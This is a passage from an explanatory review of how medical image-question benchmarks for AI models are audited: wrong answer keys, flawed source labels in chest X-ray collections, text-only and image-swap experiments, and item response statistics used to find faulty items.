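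This kind of filter also tends to keep questions with wrong keys, because a good model's correct answer to such a question is marked wrong. If 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and the filter keeps 90% of those but only 10% of the other 970, the hard set will contain 27 miskeyed questions and 97 sound ones. The share of wrong keys then rises from 3% to 22%.

To guard against this, Shao and colleagues had four medical students in their clinical years review the questions. The group discussed any question a student flagged and removed it if at least two agreed. They removed 21 questions: five with wrong answers, five with too little clinical context and 11 that were clinically irrelevant. Five is a small number for a set in which wrong answers should be overrepresented. The source sets may have had few of them, or the students may have missed some, since the questions were hard enough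 that most of the models got them wrong.

Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that "hard" here means hard for the particular models they tested. Those models score low partly because the filter selected questions they had failed. A later model with the same ability but different weaknesses would score higher. Having physicians remove bad answer keys from such a set can't remove this bias.

### Radiologists re-read the NIH chest X-rays

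Few audits have examined finished sets of imaging questions, including widely used ones such as VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA. Most of the evidence concerns the image collections that supply the answer keys, so the error rates below apply to source labels. A benchmark could have fewer errors if its builders filtered the labels well, or more if they introduced new ones.

The most informative re-check is of ChestX-ray14, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection whose labels were extracted from radiology reports by software. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, a board-certified radiologist, reviewed 50 images for each label and judged whether the finding was present. Under a permissive rule, a label passed if the image could plausibly show the finding. A stricter rule was closer to normal clinical practice.

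| Label | Correct by the builders' own estimate | Correct on re-reading, permissive rule | Correct on re-reading, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Consolidation | Not given | 80% | 66% |
| Cardiomegaly | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | Not given | 14% | 10% |

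With 50 images per label, each figure could be off by up to about 14 points, and a second radiologist might have judged some images differently. But sampling error alone can't explain the gap for cardiomegaly and atelectasis. The builders had tested their software on another collection. Oakden-Rayner argues that the labels match the reports well, but that the reports are a poor guide to what the images show. Radiologists leave out findings that the referring doctor already knows about or does not need. A report that reads only "no change compared to previous" may accompany an image with many abnormalities.

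The emphysema labels failed for a different reason. The software did not separate lung emphysema, which is damage to the air sacs, from subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, often after an injury or an operation. Air under the skin appeared in 86% of the images labelled emphysema.

Pneumothorax has the best figures in the table, but they are misleading. About 80% of the correctly labelled images showed a chest drain. In many of these the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked, so Oakden-Rayner apparently accepted the drain as evidence. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct, and that figure seems to be based on 10 to 15 images. If a benchmark used these labels, many of its pneumothorax items could be answered by spotting the drain, and the pneumothorax itself may not be visible.

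This re-read covered only findings that the labels listed as present, so it can be used to estimate how often a key is wrong, but not how often a distractor is true. For example, Oakden-Rayner noticed many unlabelled hernias, and a question about one of those images could offer "hernia" as a distractor even though the image shows one.

The images are also less varied than their number suggests. 84% of them come from patients with more than one X-ray, and 10% come from 151 patients with more than 50 each. Many of these patients were probably in intensive care, where daily images change little. If a patient's reports repeatedly leave out the same known finding, dozens of almost identical images can have the same labelling error. An auditor should therefore sample patients as well as images.

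### Other image collections

Labels can be more accurate when a radiologist assigns them while looking at the image. For MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and hand X-rays, radiologists marked each study as normal or abnormal during their usual work. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 cases without seeing the original labels. The original labels matched his for 80% of the cases he considered abnormal and 75% of those he considered normal.

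The two readings therefore differed on nearly a quarter of the cases, even for a yes-or-no label. This was partly because "abnormal" was not defined. The original labels marked 92% of cases with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease, wear that is common in older patients. Some radiologists may regard mild wear as normal for the patient's age. "Is there a fracture?" is therefore a much less ambiguous question than "Is this X-ray abnormal?"

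In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the labelling software's errors are easier to trace because the reports are available. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC-CXR report that finds no consolidation "to suggest pneumonia", yet the software labelled the image as pneumonia. They also point out that most such software labels the whole study rather than each image. If a small effusion is visible only from the side, the frontal image also gets the effusion label, and a question that shows only the frontal image can't be answered.

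According to *VisualCheXbert* (2021), a study of the gap between report labels and image labels, the CheXpert software reads only the report's summary and labels each condition positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Blank means that the summary did not mention the condition. Converting every blank to "no" would make some answer keys wrong, as with the findings that UCSF's liver reports omit. With CheXpert, the radiologist may even have described the finding elsewhere in the report.

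Benchmarks also need a rule for handling uncertain labels. *VisualCheXbert* compared a radiologist's reading of the reports with other radiologists' reading of the images, and calculated agreement twice, once counting every uncertain label as right and once counting every one as wrong. Benchmark builders could similarly report scores as a range, or they could leave out images with uncertain labels.

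Benchmark builders using ChestX-ray14 can replace some of the report labels. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023) lists several sets of labels that people made by looking at ChestX-ray14 images. One covers 810 images with 16 labels. Another, from RSNA, covers 26,684 images but records only whether pneumonia is present. The larger set can't be used for a question about pneumothorax, for example, so builders often have to choose between many images with doubtful report labels and a few hundred with better ones.

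### Model errors as a way into the questions

Another way to find faults is to have experts examine the questions that a model got wrong. For *MedQA-MM*, Wang and colleagues had two senior clinicians and a medically trained annotator sort 70 model errors by their main cause. The reviewers attributed 36 errors to the model misreading the image or reasoning badly, and the other 34 to faults in the question or its data, problems with the response or scoring, or shortcuts that misled the model.

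Wang and colleagues note that these proportions apply only to the reviewed errors. Reviewers who check only answers marked wrong miss items where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key, and items the model answered correctly from the text alone. Also reviewing a random sample of answers marked correct would reveal both.

### What an audit can miss

To estimate the error rate of a whole benchmark, an auditor needs to check items that nobody has flagged:

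overall error rate = (share flagged × error rate among flagged) + (share not flagged × error rate among the rest)

The physicians in the MedCalc-Bench audit gave an estimate only for the flagged items. When Ye and colleagues extrapolated to the full test set, they assumed that the original labels were correct on all 761 other items. They meant this to favor the original benchmark, but it leaves the second part of the formula unmeasured. They also treated the two sets of labels as nearly identical on the 761 items, although 160 of these had no new label.

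Checking a random sample of the 761 unflagged items would take little work and give an estimate of their error rate. If a physician checked 50 and found no errors, the rate could still be as high as about 6%, or some 44 items. An overall figure based on this check would be far more reliable than one based on an assumption, and a larger sample would narrow the range further.

Repeating an AI audit several times removes mainly its random mistakes. If a model errs at random on 10% of runs, the chance that it errs on at least four runs out of five is about 1 in 2,000. But if it misapplies a scoring rule and gets the item wrong on 90% of runs, at least four of the five will be wrong 92% of the time, and the agreement between runs will make the error look well supported. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their five runs used the same model and instructions.

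A model is more likely to accept wrong answers when it audits its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that vision-language models checking their own answers to medical image questions accepted 68% to 76% of the wrong ones, depending on the benchmark. Using Gemini to check GPT-4's work, as in the MedCalc-Bench audit, should reduce this problem but may not remove it, because models from different companies can learn the same error from the same public text.

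*MedBenchAgent* reports that reviewers found six faulty items in a sample of 1,000. The reviewers received the question, the options, the answer key and the original annotation, and checked whether the key followed from the annotation. If an annotator had outlined a harmless cyst as a tumour, the item would still pass. The low fault rate is good evidence that the software converted annotations into questions correctly, but not that the annotations themselves were accurate.

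### Corrected versions

When an audit finds errors in a benchmark that others have already used, its builders have to decide how to correct it. The MedCalc-Bench team released versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and began a separate "Verified" edition in December. The release notes mention repaired programs and replaced patient notes but, according to Ye and colleagues, do not explain how the labelling and exclusion rules changed.

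Scores differ greatly between versions of the benchmark. Ye and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on version 1.0 and 80.5% on version 1.2. Anthropic had published a score of 54.4% for the same model without naming the version. That is closer to the version 1.0 result, so Anthropic probably used the original labels, but outsiders can't confirm this.

Version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the test items and annotations, so the 18-point rise doesn't show the effect of correcting the keys. The new items may be easier. To isolate that effect, a builder has to keep the questions fixed and mark the same saved answers twice, once with the old key and once with the corrected one, as Ye and colleagues did with the four leading models. This takes almost no computing if researchers have kept the models' full answers and not only the scores.

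A builder can make later comparisons possible by giving each item a permanent identifier and publishing a list of changes with the old key, the new key and the reason for each. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping some items that have no valid answer and changing their key to "not answerable", so that the benchmark also tests whether a model can detect missing information. In an imaging set, one such item could be a question about tumour growth with no earlier scan, as long as the instructions allow every model to decline to answer.

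## Experiments that remove the image or change the options

An item that a model can answer without the image does not test image reading. Researchers can check for this by giving a model only the question and options. The score is called a text-only baseline. One correct answer may be luck, so the score has to come from many items and preferably several models. A model that succeeds only with the image must be using something in it, but that could be a chest drain or a hospital's marker instead of the finding. Other experiments therefore replace the image or change the options.

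| Change | What the researcher does | Result that suggests a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Gives the question and options alone | The score stays well above chance |
| Swapped image | Uses an image that makes a different option correct | The model keeps its old answer |
| Shuffled options | Changes only the order of the options | The score changes |
| Replaced distractors | Takes wrong options from other items | The text-only score falls, so the original options held a clue |
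| Options removed | Requires an answer in the model's own words | The score falls by more than the loss of lucky guesses |

### MedRCube without its images

Bao and colleagues ran six of their 33 models on MedRCube without images. Overall accuracy was 27% to 34%, compared with 25.6% for random guessing, and Bao and colleagues describe most models as close to random. Scores on the eight individual tasks vary much more than the overall scores.

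| Task | Chance | Six models, no image | Same models, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 24.2% | 17.8–38.0% | 82.6–89.2% |
| View | 23.7% | 8.7–28.0% | 56.0–71.3% |
| Imaging protocol | 24.6% | 13.3–27.7% | 31.0–40.7% |
| Organ | 24.4% | 25.3–47.2% | 69.4–84.3% |
| Location of a marked region | 23.0% | 25.0–60.0% | 33.4–55.9% |
| Abnormality | 21.4% | 4.8–27.5% | 21.2–42.0% |
| Disease | 28.6% | 25.7–35.4% | 48.4–59.4% |
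| Severity | 28.5% | 25.4–32.9% | 35.4–41.7% |

Five of the six models named the organ correctly in 40% to 47% of cases without seeing the image. Their scores rose to at least 74% with the image, so the organ items measure some image reading.

The items on marked regions have a more serious problem, because two models scored higher without the image than with it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.0% without the image and 45.3% with it, and GPT-5.1 scored 40.1% and 35.2%, respectively. Three other models gained less than five points from the image. A higher score on this task is therefore poor evidence of better image reading.

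This is hard to see in the overall average. Judging from the published percentages, the text-only run included about 1,000 marked-region items, roughly 15% of the total. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's text-only average would fall from 30.4% to about 25%, so this one task accounts for its entire advantage over guessing. Scores below chance on other tasks also lowered the averages. HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, for example, scored 4.8% on abnormalities, probably because it defaulted to an answer that was rarely correct.

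The results also depend on which model is tested. Hulu-Med-32B scored between 25% and 28% on every task without images, and adding the images raised its score on marked-region items from 25.0% to 45.9%. If Bao and colleagues had tested only this model, those items would have looked sound.

The scores do not show what is wrong with these items. Some locations may be the correct answer more often than they are distractors, or only one option may make sense for the organ in the question. Models could score lower with the image because they confuse left and right, since the patient's left side appears on the right of a standard chest radiograph. Reading a few dozen of the items alongside the models' text-only answers would be a good way to find out.

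### Text-only scores on other benchmarks

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on image questions from the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case history with one or more images. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

A patient's history can be enough for a diagnosis, so a high text-only score isn't necessarily a fault in this kind of question. These questions may still be a fair test of clinical reasoning, but they are a weak test of image reading.

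Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that had no clues in the text and that clinicians agreed required the image. Many had little more text than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still scored 37.7% without the image, compared with 20% expected by chance. It may have relied on the options or on how common each diagnosis is, or the published questions may have been in its training data.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same questions because it often refused to answer. Refusal is sensible when the image is missing, but it makes a text-only baseline misleading because questions that could be guessed without the image can seem to require it. Benchmark builders can avoid this by reporting refusals separately from wrong answers.

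The instructions in the prompt also affect the score. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues found in *Mirage* (2026) that leading models often described images they had not been given. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most types of question when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. A text-only baseline that uses such a prompt can therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer from text.

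Asadi and colleagues also divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On average, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks, three of them medical. But lucky guesses raise this ratio. On yes-or-no questions, such as the 430 they used from the radiology set VQA-RAD, random guessing is right about 50% of the time, so a model that scores 70% with images would keep about 71% of its accuracy by guessing without them.

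Their strongest evidence comes from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 chest X-ray questions. They trained a small language model on the public questions and answers without any images. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The model had learned patterns that link the benchmark's questions and options to the correct answers. A model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark may miss such patterns, so its text-only score is a lower bound on how well the questions can be answered without the images.

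This matters for RadImageNet-VQA, one of the sets on which models score lowest without images. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) used templates to generate 9,000 test questions on 1,000 CT and MRI images. For questions about disease, the wrong options came from the same body region. Without images, several existing models scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions, which is chance. On questions without options, they scored 2% to 10%, compared with 11.5% to 33% on two older sets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE.

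The older sets contain questions such as where the left renal vein connects. Anyone who knows general anatomy can answer "the inferior vena cava" without the scan. Clinicians can overlook how many of a benchmark's questions are like this. The three who rated benchmarks for Gu and colleagues agreed closely on which were solvable from text, and they rated VQA-RAD as dependent on the image.

Butsanets and colleagues' conclusion that their set is free of linguistic shortcuts is too strong, because a language model trained on the set's millions of public training questions might still find some. Every multiple-choice question about disease includes the option "no pathology seen". Always choosing it is correct for the 28.1% of images that are normal, which already beats chance. When tested without images, MedGemma-4B did almost exactly that, so it was very accurate on normal cases and very inaccurate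 on abnormal ones.

With images, the same model seemed to have the opposite bias. In tests by Butsanets and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 60.9% when no disease question offered "no pathology seen" as an option to 50.2% when all of them did. They suggest that medical models tend to assume a disease is present. A model's guesses without an image don't reliably predict how it guesses with one.

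### Filtering out questions that text can solve

Benchmark builders can also use text-only runs to decide which questions to delete. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. This cut MedXpertQA's image questions from 2,000 to 514.

Much of that loss could be due to chance. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 49% of them (1 − 0.8³), so the filter would remove about half of a sound benchmark. The filter also tends to keep questions on which the models' best guess from the text is wrong, including some with a wrong answer key. This may help explain why GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected by chance. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to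 compare the models that took part in the filtering.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, used a more lenient rule for a benchmark of radiology teaching cases. They removed 1,074 cases that four language models all answered correctly from the text. They then trained four smaller models and removed another 180 cases that all four could answer. Four models guessing at random would all be right on only 0.16% (0.2⁴) of five-option questions, so this rule removes few cases because of lucky guesses. But it keeps any case that only three of the four models can solve from the text.

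They also searched the case histories for the diagnosis itself, including synonyms and phrases such as "rule out", and removed 137 cases. A clinician or a simple search could find most of these cases without running any model.

### Swapping and editing the image

When the image is removed, the result depends on how a model behaves without one. Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced chest radiographs with a photograph of a cat. Three multimodal models that normally used the image then said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. They still gave every correct "no" they had given with the radiographs, although nothing in the photograph supported those answers.

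Swapping in another patient's radiograph avoids this problem. Lotfinia and colleagues used one replacement with the same label for the finding and one with the opposite label. A good reader would keep the answer after the first swap and change it after the second. The four systems that used the image did so far from reliably. They kept 74% to 82% of their correct answers after the first swap but changed only 48% to 60% after the second.

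Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced sample of 200 of these cases, so the radiographs contained enough information to answer most of the questions. The systems scored 50% to 73%.

Balancing the questions also removes the advantage of always giving the same answer. The language model that scored 91.8% without images on questions where every finding was present had a balanced accuracy of 49.4% on the combined presence questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates when the finding is present and when it is absent, so a constant answer scores 50%.

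For each of 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a distractor correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues see this as evidence that models rely on learned associations between images and answers, although they acknowledge that the new images may be harder. A model that ignored the image and kept its old answers would have scored far lower, which suggests that GPT-5 made some use of the images.

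As with text-only scores, an average can hide differences between tasks. *ModaLens* (2026) reports 427 swaps on OmniMedVQA, another medical image set, and each swap changed the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 12 points overall, but by 65 points on diagnosing disease and not at all on identifying anatomy.

A more precise experiment changes only the finding. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used software to fill in each lesion with surrounding tissue. As a control, they filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. They then calculated:

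evidence sensitivity gap = share "absent" after erasing the lesion − share "absent" after the control edit

Requests for a human to review the image also count as "absent". A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of 0, as does one that says "absent" whenever it detects editing. A perfect reader has a gap of 1. Nine commercial models had gaps of 0.27 to 0.47. They were right on 83% to 89% of the original lesion images but still reported the lesion on 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased.

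None of the nine models reported a finding on a blank grey image, so a test that only removed the image would have suggested that their answers depended fully on it. Some images may still have shown traces of disease after the lesion was erased, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result. The models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on the 20 of 36 erasures that specialists accepted.

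### Rare anatomy

Images of real patients can provide a similar test without any editing. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, built AdversarialAnatomyBench from 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. A model has to answer the same question about both kinds of image, such as how many kidneys are visible in a typical patient and in one whose kidneys have fused into a single organ. A model that always gives the textbook answer would be right only about the typical patient.

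Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. GPT-5 fell from 79.9% to 43.9%. Three medical students averaged 91.2% on typical anatomy and 83.0% on rare anatomy, so the rare images were somewhat harder, but not nearly enough to explain the models' decline. The models' wrong answers also followed a pattern, such as counting two separate kidneys 96% of the time for patients with one fused kidney.

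Mayer and colleagues warned eight models that the image might show rare anatomy. Seven improved by 4 to 14 points and one got worse by 6. But models that received a false hint of rare anatomy made more mistakes on typical images.

This set contains equal numbers of the two kinds of image, so its scores do not predict error rates in a hospital, where variants are rare. The set is more useful for showing what ordinary benchmarks miss. If nearly every patient in a benchmark has two kidneys, a model can count them correctly from the image or from general knowledge, and the score does not show which it used.

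### Changing the options

Gu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options in their 175 image-dependent questions. This lowered GPT-5's text-only score from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. The drop could mean that GPT-5 had memorized the original order, but another model's score did not change. When the images were included, shuffling raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 70.9%. Repeating the test with many different orders would show whether either change was more than noise.

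Replacing the distractors had a much larger effect. Gu and colleagues took substitutes from other questions in the set, which gave these results for GPT-5:

| Distractors replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

When unrelated distractors replace the original ones, GPT-5's score with the image rises because the wrong options are easy to rule out. Without the image, its score falls to exactly chance, so the original options must have helped it guess. It may have recognised the set of options from training, or the correct answer may have stood out because the distractors were variations on it, a pattern called convergence. Testing GPT-5 on newly written questions, which no model could have memorised, could separate the two explanations.

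In another version, "Unknown" replaced one distractor, and GPT-5's text-only score rose by about five points. Gu and colleagues think models treat "Unknown" as a weak distractor instead of a way to abstain. A guesser who ignores "Unknown" would make the same gain, because the chance of success rises from 20% with five options to 25% with four.

A long correct answer may help models as well as students. In the teaching cases that Yao and colleagues collected, the correct answer was the longest of five options more than half the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Models were 5 to 10 points more accurate on those items. Diagnoses with longer names might also be easier to recognise, so length may not account for the whole difference. Matched pairs of items could show how much of it is due to length.

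Removing the options applies the cover test to a model. On RadImageNet-VQA's disease questions, InternVL3.5-14B scored 47.1% with four options and 11.7% without them. Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference. If the model could answer a share *k* of the questions and guessed the rest, its score would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so 47.1% would mean that it could answer about 29%, still well above 11.7%. The options probably also helped it rule out wrong answers or find the expected term. However, free-text answers are harder to mark. Butsanets and colleagues used a language model to mark them, and it agreed with human reviewers on 90.6% of a sample of 380 answers.

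### MedRCube's shortcut measure

Bao and colleagues also looked for shortcuts without removing the image. They chose 300 images and paired a harder question about each, such as a diagnosis, with a simpler one, such as the type of scan. Each pair of answers falls into one of four groups:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Simpler question right** | A | B |
| **Simpler question wrong** | D | C |

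Their measure is the share of correct diagnoses among the cases in which the model failed the simpler question:

shortcut probability = D / (C + D)

Models that were more accurate on the harder questions also tended to have higher values on this measure, with a correlation of 0.693. Bao and colleagues conclude that stronger models are partly becoming "better gamblers" that reach correct diagnoses without the understanding that should support them.

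The correlation does not require any shortcut. Suppose a model's two answers are independent, so that failing the simpler question makes a correct diagnosis neither more nor less likely. Its diagnostic accuracy among the failed cases is then the same as its accuracy overall, and the shortcut probability equals diagnostic accuracy. For example, take two models that both answer 80% of the simpler questions correctly:

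| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 40% | 70% |
| Simpler question wrong, of 300 images | 60 | 60 |
| Correct diagnoses among those 60 | 24 | 42 |
| **Shortcut probability** | **40%** | **70%** |

Model 2 has a higher shortcut probability only because it is better at diagnosis. Across many such models, the correlation would be close to 1, so a value of 0.693 is not surprising.

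The result is evidence against the idea that a correct diagnosis always requires the simpler skill. If it always did, a model that failed the simpler question could only guess the diagnosis, and the shortcut probability would stay near chance however accurate the model was. But a model may confuse CT with MRI and still recognise a large tumour. A wrong answer key for the simpler question can also make a sound diagnosis look like a shortcut.

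The related "luck rate" is the share of correct diagnoses that come with a wrong answer to the simpler question, or D / (A + D). It exceeded 60% for LLaVA-Med and MedDr. These models scored 22% and 29% on identifying the type of scan across the full benchmark, so most of their correct diagnoses would come with a wrong answer to such a question even if the two answers were unrelated.

Comparing diagnostic accuracy after right and wrong answers to the simpler question would be more informative. In the example, the difference is zero for both models, so their diagnoses are unrelated to the simpler skill. However, the comparison needs enough wrong answers to the simpler question. A model that gets 90% of 300 such questions right misses only about 30, so its shortcut probability could be off by up to 18 points either way.

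On MedRCube's disease questions, the six models scored 26% to 35% without images and 48% to 59% with them, so most of their advantage over guessing came from the image. They could still be taking shortcuts based on irrelevant features, such as the look of images from one hospital. Erasing the disease from the image, as Gurram and colleagues did, would test for this better.

### Wrong keys and newer models

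A good text-only result does not show that the answer keys are right. If software assigned the keys of a four-option test at random, every model would score about 25% without the images, and the test would look free of clues. The models would also score about 25% with the images, which would raise suspicion. But if only some keys were wrong, the test could just look difficult. On MedRCube's questions about imaging protocols, for example, the six models scored 13% to 28% without images and only 31% to 41% with them, which could mean that the task is hard or that some keys are wrong.

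Text-only results also become outdated, because later models may have trained on the public questions. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt significantly increased accuracy without images, which suggests that the models had learned something about the benchmarks.

Newer models do not necessarily rely less on expectation. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon still reported 32% to 42% of the erased lesions in a set of images that Gurram and colleagues had held out. A text-only run needs no clinicians, so a benchmark builder can repeat it on each new model at little cost and publish the score for each task with the model's name and the date.

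## Item statistics computed from model answers

Examiners check each question against the answers that candidates gave. A benchmark builder who has saved every model's answer to every item can do the same without running the models again. A clinician can use the resulting statistics to decide which items to look at first, although the statistics can't prove that an item is faulty.

### Difficulty and discrimination

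Item difficulty, which examiners call the p-value, is the share of test-takers who answer correctly, so a high value means an easy item. According to Billings and colleagues, an item provides little information about the group if more than 95% or fewer than 30% answer it correctly. The lower limit is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Item discrimination, the correlation between item and test scores, runs from −1 to +1. One common version is:

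r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

An item's discrimination is (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p)), where M₁ is the average test score of the models that answered the item correctly, M₀ is the average score of the rest, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the item's difficulty, measured as the proportion of models that answered it correctly. Suppose 60% of models answer an item correctly and average 75% on the test, the rest average 65%, and s is 12 points. Discrimination is then (10 / 12) × √0.24, or about 0.41. A negative value means that weaker models did better on the item than stronger ones.

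Billings and colleagues give statistics for five items but do not include the items' text. The bracketed figures in the table are for the top and bottom quarters of students.

| Item | Chose the key | Chose the leading distractor | Discrimination | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% (1%, 6%) | 76% (91%, 51%) | −0.21 | Wrong key |
| 2 | 74% (90%, 60%) | 12% (3%, 25%) | +0.33 | Sound item |
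| 3 | 34% (50%, 21%) | 32% (44%, 20%) | +0.30 | Hard, or a second correct answer |
| 4 | 34% (51%, 21%) | 22% (17%, 25%) | +0.30 | Hard |
| 5 | 31% (40%, 26%) | 43% (43%, 36%) | −0.09 | Two defensible answers |

Changing the key of item 1 to its most frequently chosen distractor would raise the item's difficulty value to 76% and make its discrimination positive. An imaging item would show the same pattern if software had marked "Normal chest radiograph" as the correct answer for an image with an obvious pneumothorax. A content expert still has to confirm the new key.

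Items 3 and 4 have identical difficulty and discrimination, but only item 3 has a distractor that attracts strong students more than weak ones. A builder therefore needs the count for each option, which can't be recovered from a file that records only "right" or "wrong".

The discrimination value printed for item 5 doesn't fit its other figures. The top quarter of students chose the key more often than the bottom quarter, which implies a value of about +0.1, so the minus sign may be a misprint. The item is still suspicious because the top quarter chose another option slightly more often than the key.

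### Item response theory

Difficulty and discrimination describe an item as one group of test-takers found it. *Trusting Your Test Results* (2018), a short guide for medical educators, therefore advises repeating the analysis when a test moves to a new group, such as from medical students to residents. Item response theory tries to separate the ability of the test-taker from the properties of the item. Its two-parameter formula is:

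P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability, and exp is the exponential function. Software estimates θ, a and b together from the table of right and wrong answers, usually on a scale where the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

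For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the exponent for a weak model with θ = −1 is −1.5 × (−1 − 0.5) = 2.25, so its chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + 9.49), or about 10%. For a strong model with θ = 1.5, the exponent is −1.5 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.22), or about 82%. If a were only 0.3, the chances would be 39% and 57%, and the item would hardly separate the models.

The 10% is too low for a four-option item, since a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing. With a floor of 25%, the chances of a correct answer become 32% and 86%.

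Difficulty estimates also become unreliable when discrimination is close to zero, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The curve relating ability to the probability of a correct answer is then almost flat, and the ability at which it would cross 50% may lie far beyond that of any real model.

### A medical test taken by 71 models

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the two-parameter formula to text questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. They gave 71 language models 1,100 questions, 100 on each of 11 medical topics.

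Luo and colleagues first used factor analysis to check whether the items on each topic measure one ability. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden traits that would explain which items models tend to get right together. The researchers dropped any item that shared less than about 9% of its variance with the main trait of its topic, and any item on which stronger models did worse. This left 645 of the 1,100 items. Communication skills kept 31 of its 100 items, while most topics kept 55 to 69.

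To test the fit, Luo and colleagues estimated the items' properties from 57 models. They then estimated each remaining model's ability from 80% of the items and predicted its answers to the other 20%. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time with the reduced set and 81.2% with all the items. Part of that gain is automatic, because the screening had removed the items that fit the formula worst. They report no simple baseline, such as predicting that a model will answer correctly whenever most other models do.

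Ranking models by estimated ability instead of accuracy made little difference. Luo and colleagues compared both rankings with outside evaluations using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. Against the medical section of LMArena, where people vote on the better of two answers, tau was 0.594 for the ability ranking and 0.568 for the accuracy ranking, a difference of about eight of the 630 pairs among 36 models.

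The ability ranking was ahead on four of the six outside evaluations that Luo and colleagues emphasise and tied on the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If each of those four results were a coin toss, the ability ranking would be ahead on all four one time in 16. The results are also not independent, because two of the evaluations come from LMArena and two from another suite. Accuracy was slightly ahead on one of the four evaluations that Luo and colleagues set aside.

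The topic scores are more informative, but some are based on few items. Kimi K2 ranked 12th overall but scored almost one standard deviation higher than the overall leader, GPT-5, on communication skills. That topic has only 31 items, and Luo and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it.

### Using the statistics to find faulty items

The same kind of data can help find wrong answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If a single ability determines that score, models with more of it should be more likely to answer each sound item correctly. Models that get one item right should then be more likely to get any other item right, so no two items should be negatively correlated, and an item that correlates poorly with the rest is worth checking for errors.

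Truong and colleagues ranked the items of nine benchmarks in this way and had people with relevant expertise review the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark where the method did best, the reviewers confirmed faults in 84% of the flagged items. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as invalid, so a random sample of 50 of those questions would contain about four or five invalid ones.

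Three of the nine sets are medical, and two licensed medical professionals reviewed them. In MedQA and a professional medicine set, they found questions that refer to missing images. In a clinical knowledge set, they found questions about the "second most common" cause of something, where the answer varies by place and year, and an answer key that incorrectly lists blood lactate as falling during intense exercise.

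The confirmed faults also include marking errors. One GSM8K problem has the answer 7 dollars, but the scoring software rejected "$7.00". The answer key is correct and the software needs fixing, so a builder who deletes every flagged item would lose this one unnecessarily.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys more directly. They added a ceiling to the formula, along with the floor for guessing:

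P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

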